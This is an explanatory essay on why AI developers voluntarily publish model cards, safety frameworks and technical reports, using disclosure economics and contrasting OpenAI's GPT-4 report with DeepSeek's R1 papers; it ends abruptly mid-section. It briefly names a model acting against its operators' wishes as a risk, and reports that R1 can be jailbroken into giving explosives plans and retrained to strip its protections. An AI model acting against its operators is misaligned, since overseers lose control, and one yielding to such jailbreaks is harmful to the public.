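# Voluntary disclosure by AI developers as a basis for public oversight

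## What AI developers publish and why a company might volunteer it

Companies that build large AI models usually release a new model with a paper on its performance, a document on its uses, limits and safety tests, or both. Many have also published standing policies on dangerous capabilities, and some now publish assessments of how much danger their own models pose. Most of this began as voluntary disclosure, which is information that a developer publishes without being legally required to.

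Public oversight is the ability of governments, researchers, journalists and citizens to learn what a developer does, check it, and make it change course. Outsiders have mostly had to start from what AI companies chose to tell them, so the companies' reasons for disclosing matter. A firm that publishes to win customers will publish what customers care about, which may be of little use to a regulator. Economists have studied a similar question for more than forty years, mostly for sellers of ordinary goods and managers of listed companies. Their results explain a fair amount of what AI developers do, but the places where the theory fits badly matter a lot for oversight.

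### The documents

AI developers publish most of their information in five kinds of document. One is the technical report, which explains how a developer built a model and how well the model performs. Researchers and rival developers read these reports.

A model card is a short document that follows a template. According to *AI System Disclosures* (2024), part of an AI accountability study by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, it covers basic facts about the model, the uses its makers intend and the unintended ones they can predict, measured performance, the training and test data, and ethical caveats. The template comes from a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, which Google, OpenAI and Meta have cited in their documents. A system card also covers the product built around the model, because filters, usage rules and monitoring change what a model does in practice. Frontier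 developers, the companies training models at or near the highest level of capability, now use the name for the long document that accompanies a release and reports its test results and safeguards. *Audit Cards* (2025) lists researchers' proposals for data, agent and usage cards, and adds one for audits.

The other two, safety frameworks and risk reports, are about danger. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as help with making biological weapons, and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published an early one in September 2023. These frameworks mostly concern catastrophic risks, as GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* points out, and leave everyday behaviour to the model spec, which describes how a developer's model ought to act. A risk report, the newest of the five, is a periodic argument, with evidence,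 about how much danger the developer's models pose. Governments and safety researchers are the main audience for both.

Organizations disagree about who should be able to understand a card. In comments to NTIA, the US Chamber of Commerce wanted cards for the "average person", the Association for Computing Machinery wanted them for experts, and Mozilla thought they could give regulators a starting point for investigations. A group of Berkeley researchers called long cards "incredibly important" but said they were failing users and the people AI systems affect.

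Developers' disclosures vary widely in content. Meta's model card for its first Llama model broke the training data down by source, with 67% from one filtered web collection. Its card for Llama 2 mentioned only a "new mix of data from publicly available sources". Google's card for PaLM 2 discussed intended uses and limitations but had little on training data. When NTIA wrote, Google had released no such document for Bard, the chatbot that ran on PaLM 2. BigScience, an open research project, published a model card, a detailed dataset card and a technical paper for its BLOOMZ model. A much smaller organisation therefore told outsiders more about its data than Google did, and the voluntary system could not make Google match it.

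Companies began publishing all five kinds of document voluntarily. Two sets of public commitments then set out some of what they would disclose. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would report publicly on the capabilities and limits of significant new models, and share information with governments and one another about dangerous capabilities and attempts to bypass safeguards. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish safety frameworks, set thresholds beyond which they would consider a risk intolerable, and share more detail with trusted parties such as their home governments. Neither set was legally binding, and the companies' record of keeping them is mixed. California and the European Union have since made some of these disclosures a legal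 requirement.

### What an overseer needs from a disclosure

A company can publish hundreds of pages without making it any easier for outsiders to oversee it. Disclosure is useful if it meets five tests: it is relevant, it is complete, outsiders can check that it is true, it is timely, and someone who reads it can act on it.

Which information is relevant depends on the decision a reader has to make. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) borrows the idea of material information from financial reporting. Information is material if omitting or misstating it could reasonably be expected to change a reader's decision. Investors decide where to put capital, governments what to regulate, and civil society groups what to campaign about. A benchmark score may help a customer or a researcher but mean very little to a legislator. Legislators often need less technical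 information, such as where the real risks are concentrated and who in the company is responsible for them.

A relevant document can still omit damaging information. Outsiders have trouble judging whether a document is complete because a gap can have several causes. NTIA notes that when a model card describes the architecture at length but omits the training data, readers cannot tell whether executives chose that emphasis or something about the system explains it. Standard formats help because an empty field in a required form is at least visible. Without them, readers must already know what to look for to notice that it is missing.

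The hardest requirement for disclosure is that outsiders can check whether it is true. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, commissioned by California's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call for information to be "available, shareable, legible, and verifiable", and argue that transparency often fails to produce accountability without a separate means of verification. They cite the energy industry, where companies understood the climate effects of their products better than the public did and did not fully share what they knew. Proposals for checking AI developers predate ChatGPT. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) suggested outside audits, red-team exercises (in which people attack a system to find its faults), bounties for finding bias and safety problems, and shared records of incidents.

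Timeliness means information arrives while it can still affect the decision. Allison-Hope and Wallace ask for a regular, predictable schedule, as with company accounts. For AI, disclosure at public release may already be too late, because a company can use a model internally for months beforehand, and some risks (theft of the model, or the model acting against its operators' wishes) begin during that internal use.

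Bommasani and colleagues would often favour disclosure to the public over disclosure to officials alone, because journalists, academics and citizens are often the first to notice harm. But disclosure changes nothing unless it reaches someone who can act on it. A journalist can embarrass a company, a customer can leave, and a regulator with legal powers can stop a release.

### Why silence ought to look bad

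According to a well-known argument, sellers will disclose everything voluntarily. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with boxes of apples. A box holds between 0 and 100 apples. Only the seller knows the number, and any label must be true. Suppose the label reads "at least six apples". A buyer can work out that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer can infer that a box with no label is empty.

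Economists use the term "unraveling" for the process in which firms disclose one group after another because buyers mark down those that stay silent. Smith illustrates it in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, from a Stanford course, with students deciding whether to reveal their grades. If firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and buyers pay exactly what they expect the quality to be, they pay 50 when every firm is silent. Firms above 50 do better by disclosing, so they disclose. The remaining silent firms average 25, so buyers lower their price to 25. Firms between 25 and 50 then disclose too, and the price for silent firms drops to 12.5. This continues because the best of the silent firms always loses by being grouped with the rest, and it stops only when all but the very worst have disclosed.

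In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for what he called persuasion games, in which an interested party chooses which facts to show a decision-maker. One of his examples is a firm facing its regulator, which is close to an AI developer's situation. The decision-maker does best to adopt "extreme skepticism" and assume that anything withheld is as bad as it could be. The interested party can then do no better than to disclose everything.

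If this held for AI, voluntary disclosure would be enough. Under Grossman's assumptions, a law compelling disclosure would add nothing to a law against lying. But those assumptions are strong. Disclosure must be free, the firm must know its own quality, and buyers must know that it does. Buyers must also be able to verify what the firm tells them, including, as Milgrom observes, a statement like "I have reported everything I know." Later economists relaxed these conditions one at a time and each time found a different reason for a firm to stay silent.

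### The price of telling rivals

Disclosure usually costs a firm money, because verifying claims is expensive and competitors can learn from what it publishes. The loss from informing competitors is called the proprietary cost. Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 added a fixed cost of disclosure to the theory, and even a small one stops the unraveling partway.

The same firms, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 100, now pay c to disclose. If every firm below quality T stays silent, buyers expect the silent firms to average T/2 and pay them that. A firm at T gets T − c if it discloses, and it must be indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c. Firms below 20 stay silent when disclosure costs 10, and firms below 60 do when it costs 30. Once the cost reaches 50, half the range, no firm discloses.

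Buyers know that silent firms are worse than average, so they pay less. But they can no longer conclude that a silent firm is the worst possible, since a firm at 55 facing a cost of 30 has a good commercial reason to say nothing. A developer that withholds its training methods can always give this reason, and outsiders usually cannot find out how large the cost is.

Smith mentions a common criticism of the fixed disclosure cost, which is that it should depend on what the firm has to reveal. The effect of disclosure then depends largely on how rivals react. A firm with a lead that nobody can close gains by advertising it, because the news discourages rivals. Other good news, such as strong demand for a new kind of product, attracts them. In that case, the firms with the most impressive news may be the ones that withhold it, whereas in Verrecchia's model they are the ones that disclose it.

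*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this reversal for AI safety. The paper opens with Anthropic's announcement on April 7, 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The warning helped defenders fix the software, but it also revealed to every competitor that Anthropic had a model that could find such vulnerabilities. In Ding's theoretical model, a laboratory has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and chooses whether to warn the public. A warning lets defenders reduce the danger, but a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. A laboratory with a valuable lead loses more when that happens, so it withholds its evidence more often.

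In Ding's illustration, which uses made-up numbers to show the mechanism, 18% of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding report it, against 28% of less advanced ones, and the rival speeds up after about 61% of warnings. A larger reward for reporting produces more warnings, but it also makes the rival react more often, and a large enough reward raises the chance of an accident. Adding a confidential channel to defenders alongside the public one works much better in the example. The rival then speeds up after only about 8% of public warnings, and between 31% and 33% of both kinds of laboratory report, publicly or in confidence. Ding says that the public record cannot establish whether Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. The direction of the effect still seems plausible, which is uncomfortable because the laboratories that an overseer most wants to hear from have the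 most reason to keep quiet.

Policy proposals have also moved towards restricted disclosure. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that developers report to government but not to competitors, leave architecture and training methods out of incident reports, and remove names from some information that could damage a reputation. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured several tiers of disclosure for different audiences. They also suggested legal protection for firms that report, which may otherwise have strong reasons to suppress what they find. Confidential channels lower the proprietary cost of disclosure, but they exclude journalists, outside researchers and citizens. Oversight then depends on whether the officials who receive the reports read them and use their powers.

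### When nobody knows whether the firm looked

Companies sometimes stay silent for reasons unrelated to rivals. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. One of his answers was that outsiders may not know whether the manager has the information, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a later study, likewise finds that unraveling breaks down when the audience is unsure what the speaker knows.

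Imagine 100 developers, again with quality spread evenly from 0 to 100. Of these, 25 never ran the relevant safety test and cannot prove that they didn't. Disclosure is free. Developers that ran the test hide their results if their quality is below a threshold T, which solves p(50 − T) = (1 − p)T²/200, where p is the share of developers that did not test. When p is a quarter, T is about 33.

Counting confirms this. Of the 75 firms that tested, a third, or 25, have results below 33 and hide them. Their results average about 17. The 25 untested firms average 50, because they are no different from the population as a whole. The average across both groups is 33, which is what buyers pay a silent firm and exactly what the firm on the threshold would get by disclosing. Half of all developers are silent, and half of those are hiding bad results, but an outsider cannot tell which ones.

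The fewer firms test, the easier it is for a firm to hide a poor result by staying silent. If half the firms had never tested, the disclosure threshold would rise to about 41. Disclosure costs and untested firms can also raise the threshold together, and *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) gives an equation that includes both. With a disclosure cost of 10 and a quarter of firms untested, the threshold is 44, higher than either friction produces alone.

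| Situation | Tested firms disclose above | What buyers pay a silent firm | Firms that stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is free and every firm has tested | 0 | 0 | none |
| Disclosure costs 10 | 20 | 10 | 20% |
| Disclosure costs 30 | 60 | 30 | 60% |
| Disclosure is free, a quarter of firms never tested | 33 | 33 | 50% |
| Disclosure costs 10, a quarter of firms never tested | 44 | 34 | 58% |

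A developer can still gain by testing. If tests are free and a firm can hide a bad result, it should test. In the example with a quarter of firms untested, a firm that tests can expect about 56 on average, against 33 for one that does not. But a test that costs more than the difference, about 22, is a poor investment, and a firm that already suspects a result below 33 gains nothing by confirming it. Knowing about a bad result can also hurt a firm if the result would trigger a promise to delay a release or turn up later in a lawsuit. Rules can weaken the incentive to test further. If a law requires firms to publish every result but does not require them to test, buyers can correctly take silence to mean "untested" and pay a silent firm 50. A firm that tests will also get 50 on average, so it loses whatever it spends on the test. An overseer who wants results therefore has to ask for testing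 as well as publication.

### What a developer stands to gain

For a business customer choosing between models, silence about performance is a bad sign. Capability claims also most resemble Grossman's apples, because a customer can try the model on its own work and find out within days whether the advertised score was a useful guide. Both points help explain why developers publish benchmark results so freely.

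Recruits and investors read these documents too. Researchers can see from a technical report that a company does interesting work and might give them public credit for theirs, while a serious safety framework may reassure those who worry about what they would be building. Investors want to know about anything that threatens the company's finances, and Allison-Hope and Wallace cite the backlash against data centres as an example of public opinion becoming a business risk. A private company can largely decide what to tell its investors, but securities law governs what it must disclose when it prepares to sell shares to the public.

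Reputation motivates companies over a longer period, and it helps explain why they sometimes publish bad news. Bertomeu and colleagues found that a substantial share of managers' earnings forecasts were negative surprises, which the classic theories rule out. They explain this by proposing that the cost of disclosing varies between firms in ways outsiders cannot see, and that some firms benefit from disclosure. Smith's lecture suggests possible benefits. A manager may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or may fear being sued for withholding the news. An AI developer may likewise publish an embarrassing test result so that people are more likely to believe its next reassuring one.

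A company may also hope that disclosure will shape regulation, delay it or make it unnecessary. According to Allison-Hope and Wallace, Anthropic publishes reports on how people misuse its models partly to give policymakers real cases to work from. Supplying those cases gives a company some influence over which problems lawmakers consider. Early movers can also influence the form of later rules. NTIA observed that the proposed EU AI Act contained a list of required documentation similar to the one in the 2019 model card paper. When companies made the White House commitments in 2023, Congress had passed no general law on AI, and companies that promised to report could at least argue that such a law was not needed yet.

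Developers may also publish to put pressure on each other. Once one company reports how its model did on a test for dangerous biological knowledge, people ask the others for their results, and refusing looks worse than before. This is unraveling on a small scale, and a single willing company can start it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* describes a more cooperative version, in which developers show one another that they follow shared norms so that none feels forced to cut corners.

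None of these motives is disreputable, but few directly encourage companies to publish what an overseer needs. Customers reward information about performance. Investors care more about risks to the company than about the harm it might cause others. Regulation and peer pressure come closest, but their influence depends on whether companies believe that a law might pass or that rivals are watching.

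### Where the theory fits badly

The largest problem is verifying what companies disclose. Grossman confined his main result to statements that a third party can verify cheaply after the sale, such as the weight of a diamond or the number of oranges in a box. He excluded claims like "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" because nobody can say exactly what would make them true. Dye (1986) also acknowledged in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* that his results depend on managers being able to make verifiable announcements.

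Much of what AI developers publish is hard for outsiders to check. They can rerun a public benchmark on a released model, but they usually cannot rerun a test on an unreleased version, inspect the training data, or read the logs of how staff used the model internally. Promises about future conduct cannot be checked when a company makes them. Even the passage of time does little to test the most serious claims. If a developer judges its model very unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon, a year will probably pass without such an attack whether the judgement was careful or careless. Laws against deception cover some of these statements, but proving that a risk estimate was dishonest is far harder than proving that a simple count was false.

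When claims are hard to check, a company can gain more by looking trustworthy than by being open. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) makes this argument mainly about what AI systems produce for their users. It argues that companies can increase usage with cues of trustworthiness instead of information that users could verify. The same could happen with the documents companies publish. A system card with many charts and a sober tone looks candid, and most readers will never test any of its claims.

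Long disclosures cause a separate problem. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of many facts. The salesman then reports the few most favourable ones, and a rational buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst he has heard. It is reasonable to read a list of benchmark scores the same way, though most people probably don't.

It is also unclear what counts as good news. The theory assumes that firms can be ranked on a single scale and that everybody prefers a higher number. But a model's skill at finding software flaws is a selling point to a security company and a hazard to a government. Developers may also not know where they stand on the scale. Bommasani and colleagues describe the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature and point to the lack of a rigorous science of evaluation. A company can run every available test and still not know whether its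 model is dangerous, so it may really be in the position of Dye's uninformed firm, not just pretending to be.

Milgrom's unraveling argument fits AI most awkwardly on the question of who penalises a vague disclosure. The argument relies on buyers who suspect the worst and therefore pay less. A company that buys an AI coding assistant has little reason to pay less because the developer was vague about biological weapons, since the people such a weapon would harm are mostly not the developer's customers. Those people may suspect the worst, but their suspicion costs the developer nothing unless a regulator, a court or a large investor takes up their case.

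Grossman's answer for quality that nobody can verify was a warranty against failures that everyone can see, such as a carmaker's promise to repair a car that breaks down. Similarly, an AI developer could agree to pay for losses that its model causes. This might work for ordinary faults, but it works poorly for catastrophes because no company could pay for the damage.

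## GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1: what an established firm and a newcomer disclosed

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than four months after launching ChatGPT, which had made it the best-known AI company in the world. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, was little known outside the field when it released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Each company published a technical report with its model, though no law required it to. OpenAI disclosed almost nothing in its report about how to build GPT-4, while DeepSeek explained its training method step by step and let anyone download the model.

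Competition accounts for much of this difference, since a leading firm gives more away to rivals when it discloses. OpenAI was more open about risk, however. It published a long account of GPT-4's dangers when it released the model, while DeepSeek published its safety results about eight months after R1, once a journal's reviewers had asked for more information.

### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company made the model in one short paragraph. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all language models. OpenAI first trained it to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in public and licensed data, then used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train it to give answers that human raters preferred. OpenAI said it was withholding the model's size and the rest of its architecture, the hardware, the amount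 of computation, how it built the dataset, and the training method. Readers could at least tell what was missing, which NTIA found they often cannot do with model cards.

OpenAI gave two reasons for its omissions, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", but did not say which omissions each one explained. Competition seems the better explanation for most of them. A detailed training recipe might conceivably help someone build a dangerous model, but it is harder to see how the number of chips would. Rivals, however, could have used that number to estimate what a model of this quality costs.

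OpenAI did describe one piece of research at length, a way of forecasting a model's performance before training it. Its researchers fitted a curve, L(C) = aCᵇ + c, to the results of smaller models. L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, C is the computation used in training, and c is the part of the loss that more computation can't remove. The curve predicted GPT-4's loss accurately, even though some of the smaller models used only a ten-thousandth of its computation. The chart of these results shows computation only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can judge the forecast but can't tell how much computation OpenAI used.

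OpenAI was much more open about performance, which customers could soon check for themselves. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor had scored around the bottom 10%. Alongside this result, OpenAI reported some poor ones, such as a rating below the 5th percentile in Codeforces programming contests. It also admitted that the training data had accidentally included parts of one benchmark, and it left that benchmark out of its results.

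The system card at the end of the GPT-4 report covers bias, disinformation, over-reliance, privacy, cybersecurity and weapons proliferation, and describes how outside experts attacked the model to find its faults. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, credits GPT-4 with setting a pattern for the industry by presenting benchmarks, safety findings and limitations together. However, *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), written within weeks of the release, criticizes the GPT-4 report for omitting almost all the details needed to understand the architecture.

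OpenAI also said it was "committed to independent auditing" and planned to give further technical details to outside parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. The report does not name an auditor or give a date.

### What DeepSeek gave away

DeepSeek spread its disclosure over two reports. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes V3, the base model on which the company built R1. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning it sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network and leaves the rest idle. It has 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but uses only 37 billion for any one token. The report gives the equations for this routing, as well as the number of chips used and the computing time for each stage of training.

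*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how the company taught the base model to reason. For each question, the model writes 16 answers. A program then marks them, checking final answers to maths problems against known solutions and running code against tests. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0 (ignoring a second reward for correct formatting), the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, with limits on how far the model can move in each step.

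At this stage the model needs no worked examples from people. DeepSeek reports that the model's accuracy on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. The later version of the paper also gives settings such as the learning rate and the number of steps, and results for intermediate models, one of which did worse at mathematics than the version before it. A well-equipped laboratory could try to reproduce DeepSeek's work from this description, but could not do the same for GPT-4 from what OpenAI disclosed.

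| Item | OpenAI on GPT-4, March 2023 | DeepSeek on V3 and R1, December 2024 and January 2025 | DeepSeek's additions, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformer, no further detail | Mixture of experts, with equations | No major change |
| Size | Withheld | 671 billion parameters, 37 billion active | No change |
| Training data | "Publicly available" and licensed | 14.8 trillion tokens, little on sources | Web pages and e-books, some containing OpenAI models' answers |
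| Compute | Withheld | 2.788 million GPU hours for V3 | 80 hours on 512 chips for R1's final run |
| Cost | Withheld | $5.576 million for V3, at an assumed hourly rate | $294,000 for R1, on top of V3 |
| Training method | One sentence | Algorithm and reward rules | More settings and intermediate results |
| Capability tests | Exams and benchmarks | Benchmarks | More benchmarks and analysis |
| Risk tests | Long system card | No separate safety report | Safety benchmarks and jailbreak tests |
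| Weights | Withheld | Free to download | No change |

The two companies were most alike on training data. Both said very little about where it came from, though data is what authors, publishers and privacy regulators most want to know about. DeepSeek was open about its training method, but disclosing data sources could invite lawsuits.

### What the reviewers got

*Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper in September 2025. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025), citing the journal, reported that R1 was the first major language model to go through formal peer review. Reviewers asked DeepSeek to describe the model in less human terms and give more detail on data and safety. According to Particle.news' *Nature Publishes DeepSeek R1 Paper, Detailing $294,000 Training and H800 Cluster*, the review led to new disclosures on safety evaluation and data contamination, in which test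 questions leak into training data.

The revised paper also responds to a suspicion that R1 owed its abilities to the output of American models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that DeepSeek's researchers denied relying on that output. The paper says that V3's base data came only from ordinary web pages and e-books, but acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. This admission is useful, but outsiders cannot test the denial because DeepSeek has not released the data.

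DeepSeek wrote that attackers could get R1 to produce dangerous material, including plans for making explosives, and that its reasoning ability made such plans more workable. DeepSeek rated the safety of the model alone as "moderate", about level with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and rated it higher with a separate "risk control system" running alongside it. Someone who downloads the weights does not get that system and would have to build their own. They can also retrain the model to remove its protections, as DeepSeek warned.

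This disclosure was relevant and fairly frank, but it came late. People had downloaded the model 10.9 million times by the time the *Nature* paper appeared, and a company cannot recall a downloaded model. Anyone who wanted to know the risks before using or hosting R1 needed the safety section in January, when the model was released.

The reviewers thought the exercise worthwhile. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI platform Hugging Face, told *Nature* that without a norm of sharing most of the process publicly, "it becomes very hard to evaluate whether these systems pose risks". Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", but thought it too early to draw conclusions about what happens inside the model. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, published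 on a Springer Nature site, objects to the limited safety evaluations, the claims of low cost and the review process itself, and calls for independent audits and mandatory documentation of data.

The critic has a point about the limits of journal review. Reviewers can question an argument and test a model that is free to download, but they do not normally inspect a company's computing bills or read its training data. The review made DeepSeek's account more complete, but the figures behind it still rested mostly on the company's word.

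### The $5.6 million model

The most famous number in either company's documents is DeepSeek's estimate that training V3 cost $5.576 million. DeepSeek used Nvidia H800 chips, a version made for the Chinese market. It reported 2.664 million GPU hours (one chip running for one hour) for the main training, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model could handle and 5,000 for the final adjustments, a total of 2.788 million. It then multiplied the total by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for each chip. At $4 an hour, the estimate would have been $11.2 million.

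The reported computing time is believable. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per active parameter per token, so V3 needed roughly 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴. Over the reported hours, each chip would have averaged about 340 trillion calculations per second, around a third of the H800's rated speed in standard 16-bit arithmetic. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses its own formulas to estimate 2.5 million GPU hours and calls the agreement "remarkably good". These checks show that DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with each other, but they cannot prove that the company used 14.8 trillion tokens, because that figure also comes from DeepSeek.

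The $5.576 million total leaves out many costs. DeepSeek said directly beneath the calculation that it excluded earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The total also excludes salaries and, because it is based on a rental rate for GPU hours, the price of buying the cluster of 2,048 chips. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the output of an early R1-type model, whose cost is not in the table either. The total is closer to the cost of repeating the final run for a team that already knows what to do.

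DeepSeek did not disclose the cost of training R1 itself until September 2025, when it gave a figure of $294,000. At $2 per GPU hour, that would pay for 147,000 hours. The final run used 512 chips for 80 hours, or about 41,000 GPU hours, so the rest presumably went to earlier stages such as the experimental model R1-Zero. The figure again excludes the base model, so it covers only the last step in a much longer process.

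Investors reacted before these details were available. DeepSeek had published V3's cost in December 2024, but the market fell in late January, after R1's release. Scientific American reported that the model "made the US stock market plummet", and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a single day. Investors seem to have treated the cost of one training run as the cost of catching up with OpenAI, and concluded that the industry would need fewer chips.

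DeepSeek had printed the caveat next to the figure, so it is hard to call the disclosure dishonest, but the figure still misled people once it circulated without the caveat. OpenAI made this worse by not disclosing what GPT-4 cost. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, sets V3's $5.6 million beside an estimate of $50–100 million for GPT-4, but nobody outside OpenAI could say whether the estimate covered the same expenses. When a leading firm withholds its costs, the comparison depends on what a challenger chooses to disclose, and the challenger has an incentive to make its own costs look low.

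A like-for-like comparison is less dramatic but still impressive. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Meta needed 30.84 million GPU hours, on better chips, for its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, eleven times V3's total. Llama uses all its parameters for every token, which is also eleven times the 37 billion that V3 uses, so V3's mixture-of-experts design could account for most of the difference. The paper also mentions doubts about DeepSeek's figures and quotes the company's chief executive, who said that money had "never been the problem" and that bans on shipments of advanced chips were. A firm under export controls has some reason to keep quiet about how many chips it has, but that would affect the apparent size of its research budget more than the calculation for one training run.

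*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, uses the same format for MiniMax-M1, a model from another Chinese developer. Its table lists three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 H800s, which is 258,048 GPU hours and $0.53 million, again about $2 an hour.

### Why a challenger gives more away

An unknown company needs people to believe its claims, and downloadable weights are about the best proof of performance it can offer. Anyone with enough hardware can run the model and compare the results with the published scores. Open weights also bring users quickly, since a free model requires no sales team or contract.

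Disclosure also benefits researchers. The R1 paper credits individuals with particular inventions, including the scoring algorithm described above. OpenAI also listed contributors to GPT-4, but it could not let them explain most of their contributions.

Openness can hurt the leader as well. If customers can run a good model for the cost of the hardware, a company that charges for a slightly better one must cut its prices or show that the difference is worth paying for. DeepSeek could afford to give its model away because a hedge fund backed it. In August 2025, seven months after R1, OpenAI released its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, as Fortune (2025) reported. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the aim was to put AI "into the hands of the most people possible". R1 may not have caused the decision, but it had increased the pressure on OpenAI to release weights.

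The market leader loses more by publishing its methods because its rivals have more to learn from it. If it publishes a training trick that cuts costs by a fifth, every rival gets the same saving and the leader loses an advantage. If the company in tenth place publishes the same trick, the leader may already know it, and the companies in between were ahead anyway. The leader also has less to gain from publishing, because customers already trust its products.

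If this reasoning is right, companies will become more secretive as they succeed. There is some evidence for this in VentureBeat's description of laboratories once known for open models moving towards paid business products at the start of 2026. But Meta, another large supplier of open models, pulled back from the frontier after Llama 4 was poorly received in April 2025, which suggests that failure can also make a company less open.

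### Cases that complicate the pattern

Microsoft is a long-established company, but in June 2026 it published the size of its MAI-Thinking-1 model, which has a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active, in a report billed as a "deep dive" into how it built the model. Microsoft AI (2026) said it hoped to encourage a transparent and science-driven approach. Microsoft was also trying to show that it could train competitive models from scratch, without copying anyone else's. It was a challenger in the market for models, so the theory fits this case if a company's position in that market matters more than its age or size.

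Reflection AI is a harder case. In October 2025, when it was about 18 months old, it raised $2 billion to build what its chief executive called the "American DeepSeek". According to TBPN Digest (2025), its pitch was that many businesses could not use Chinese models for legal and compliance reasons, so they would want an open one trained in the United States. The company first aimed to release a model in early 2026. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, later found that the release had been delayed and that Reflection still had no public foundation model, only an agent that ran on other companies' models.

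The company released Beam 1.0, its first open-weight model, on October 16, 2026, and the technical report in November. Before either appeared, investors had valued the company at $25 billion in a March funding round, and its staff had grown from about 60 to about 230 within a year, according to FutureSearch. Private investors can ask for information that the public never sees. Even so, a convincing promise of future openness can evidently be enough for a newcomer to raise billions or hire researchers before it publishes a model.

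When Beam came out, it scored 18 on a combined index of benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and FutureSearch thought the company's prospects were unpromising. Open weights also let everyone see a model's weaknesses, which may be one reason for a developer to announce openness early but wait to release the weights.

Whether a company releases a model's weights is also a poor guide to what else it will disclose. The table from *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 2.1 million GPU hours for OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss, but no token count or cost. For Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, it lists a chip count but no training time. Apertus, a Swiss public-sector model, has figures for tokens, chips and hours. This fuller disclosure is probably due more to its makers having no shareholders to protect than to their being new to the field.

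Leading companies still say little about training data. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*, an issue of the newsletter The Batch, lists four sources for GPT-5.6: the public web, licensed data, OpenAI's users and human trainers. OpenAI had named two sources in 2023. *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* reports that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5 on public and proprietary data, including websites and the output of other models. Neither description would help an author find out whether a company had used their book.

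The same two articles have much more on safeguards. OpenAI scans every GPT-5.6 conversation for signs of biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and Anthropic kept cybersecurity tasks out of Claude Opus 5's training. Leading developers can publish such information with little risk to their lead, because it does not teach rivals how to train a better model. They also have business customers and governments to reassure. A company that gives away its weights has less to report, since it cannot monitor people who run the model on their own computers.

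Even so, a longer risk section does not necessarily leave outsiders better informed. DeepSeek disclosed less about risk than OpenAI did, but outsiders could find out more about R1 because any university could run its own safety tests and publish the results without asking DeepSeek. They could test GPT-4 only through the service OpenAI chose to offer, under its terms of use and for as long as it kept the model available. However, nobody, including DeepSeek, could withdraw R1 if the test results were bad.

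### The loss curves of late 2026

In late 2026 two leading developers published data about pretraining that, according to the theory, they should have kept secret. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Companies track progress in this stage by loss, the measure that OpenAI had forecast for GPT-4, or by the closely related measure of perplexity, and lower is better for both. A log-perplexity of 0.69, in natural logarithms, means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

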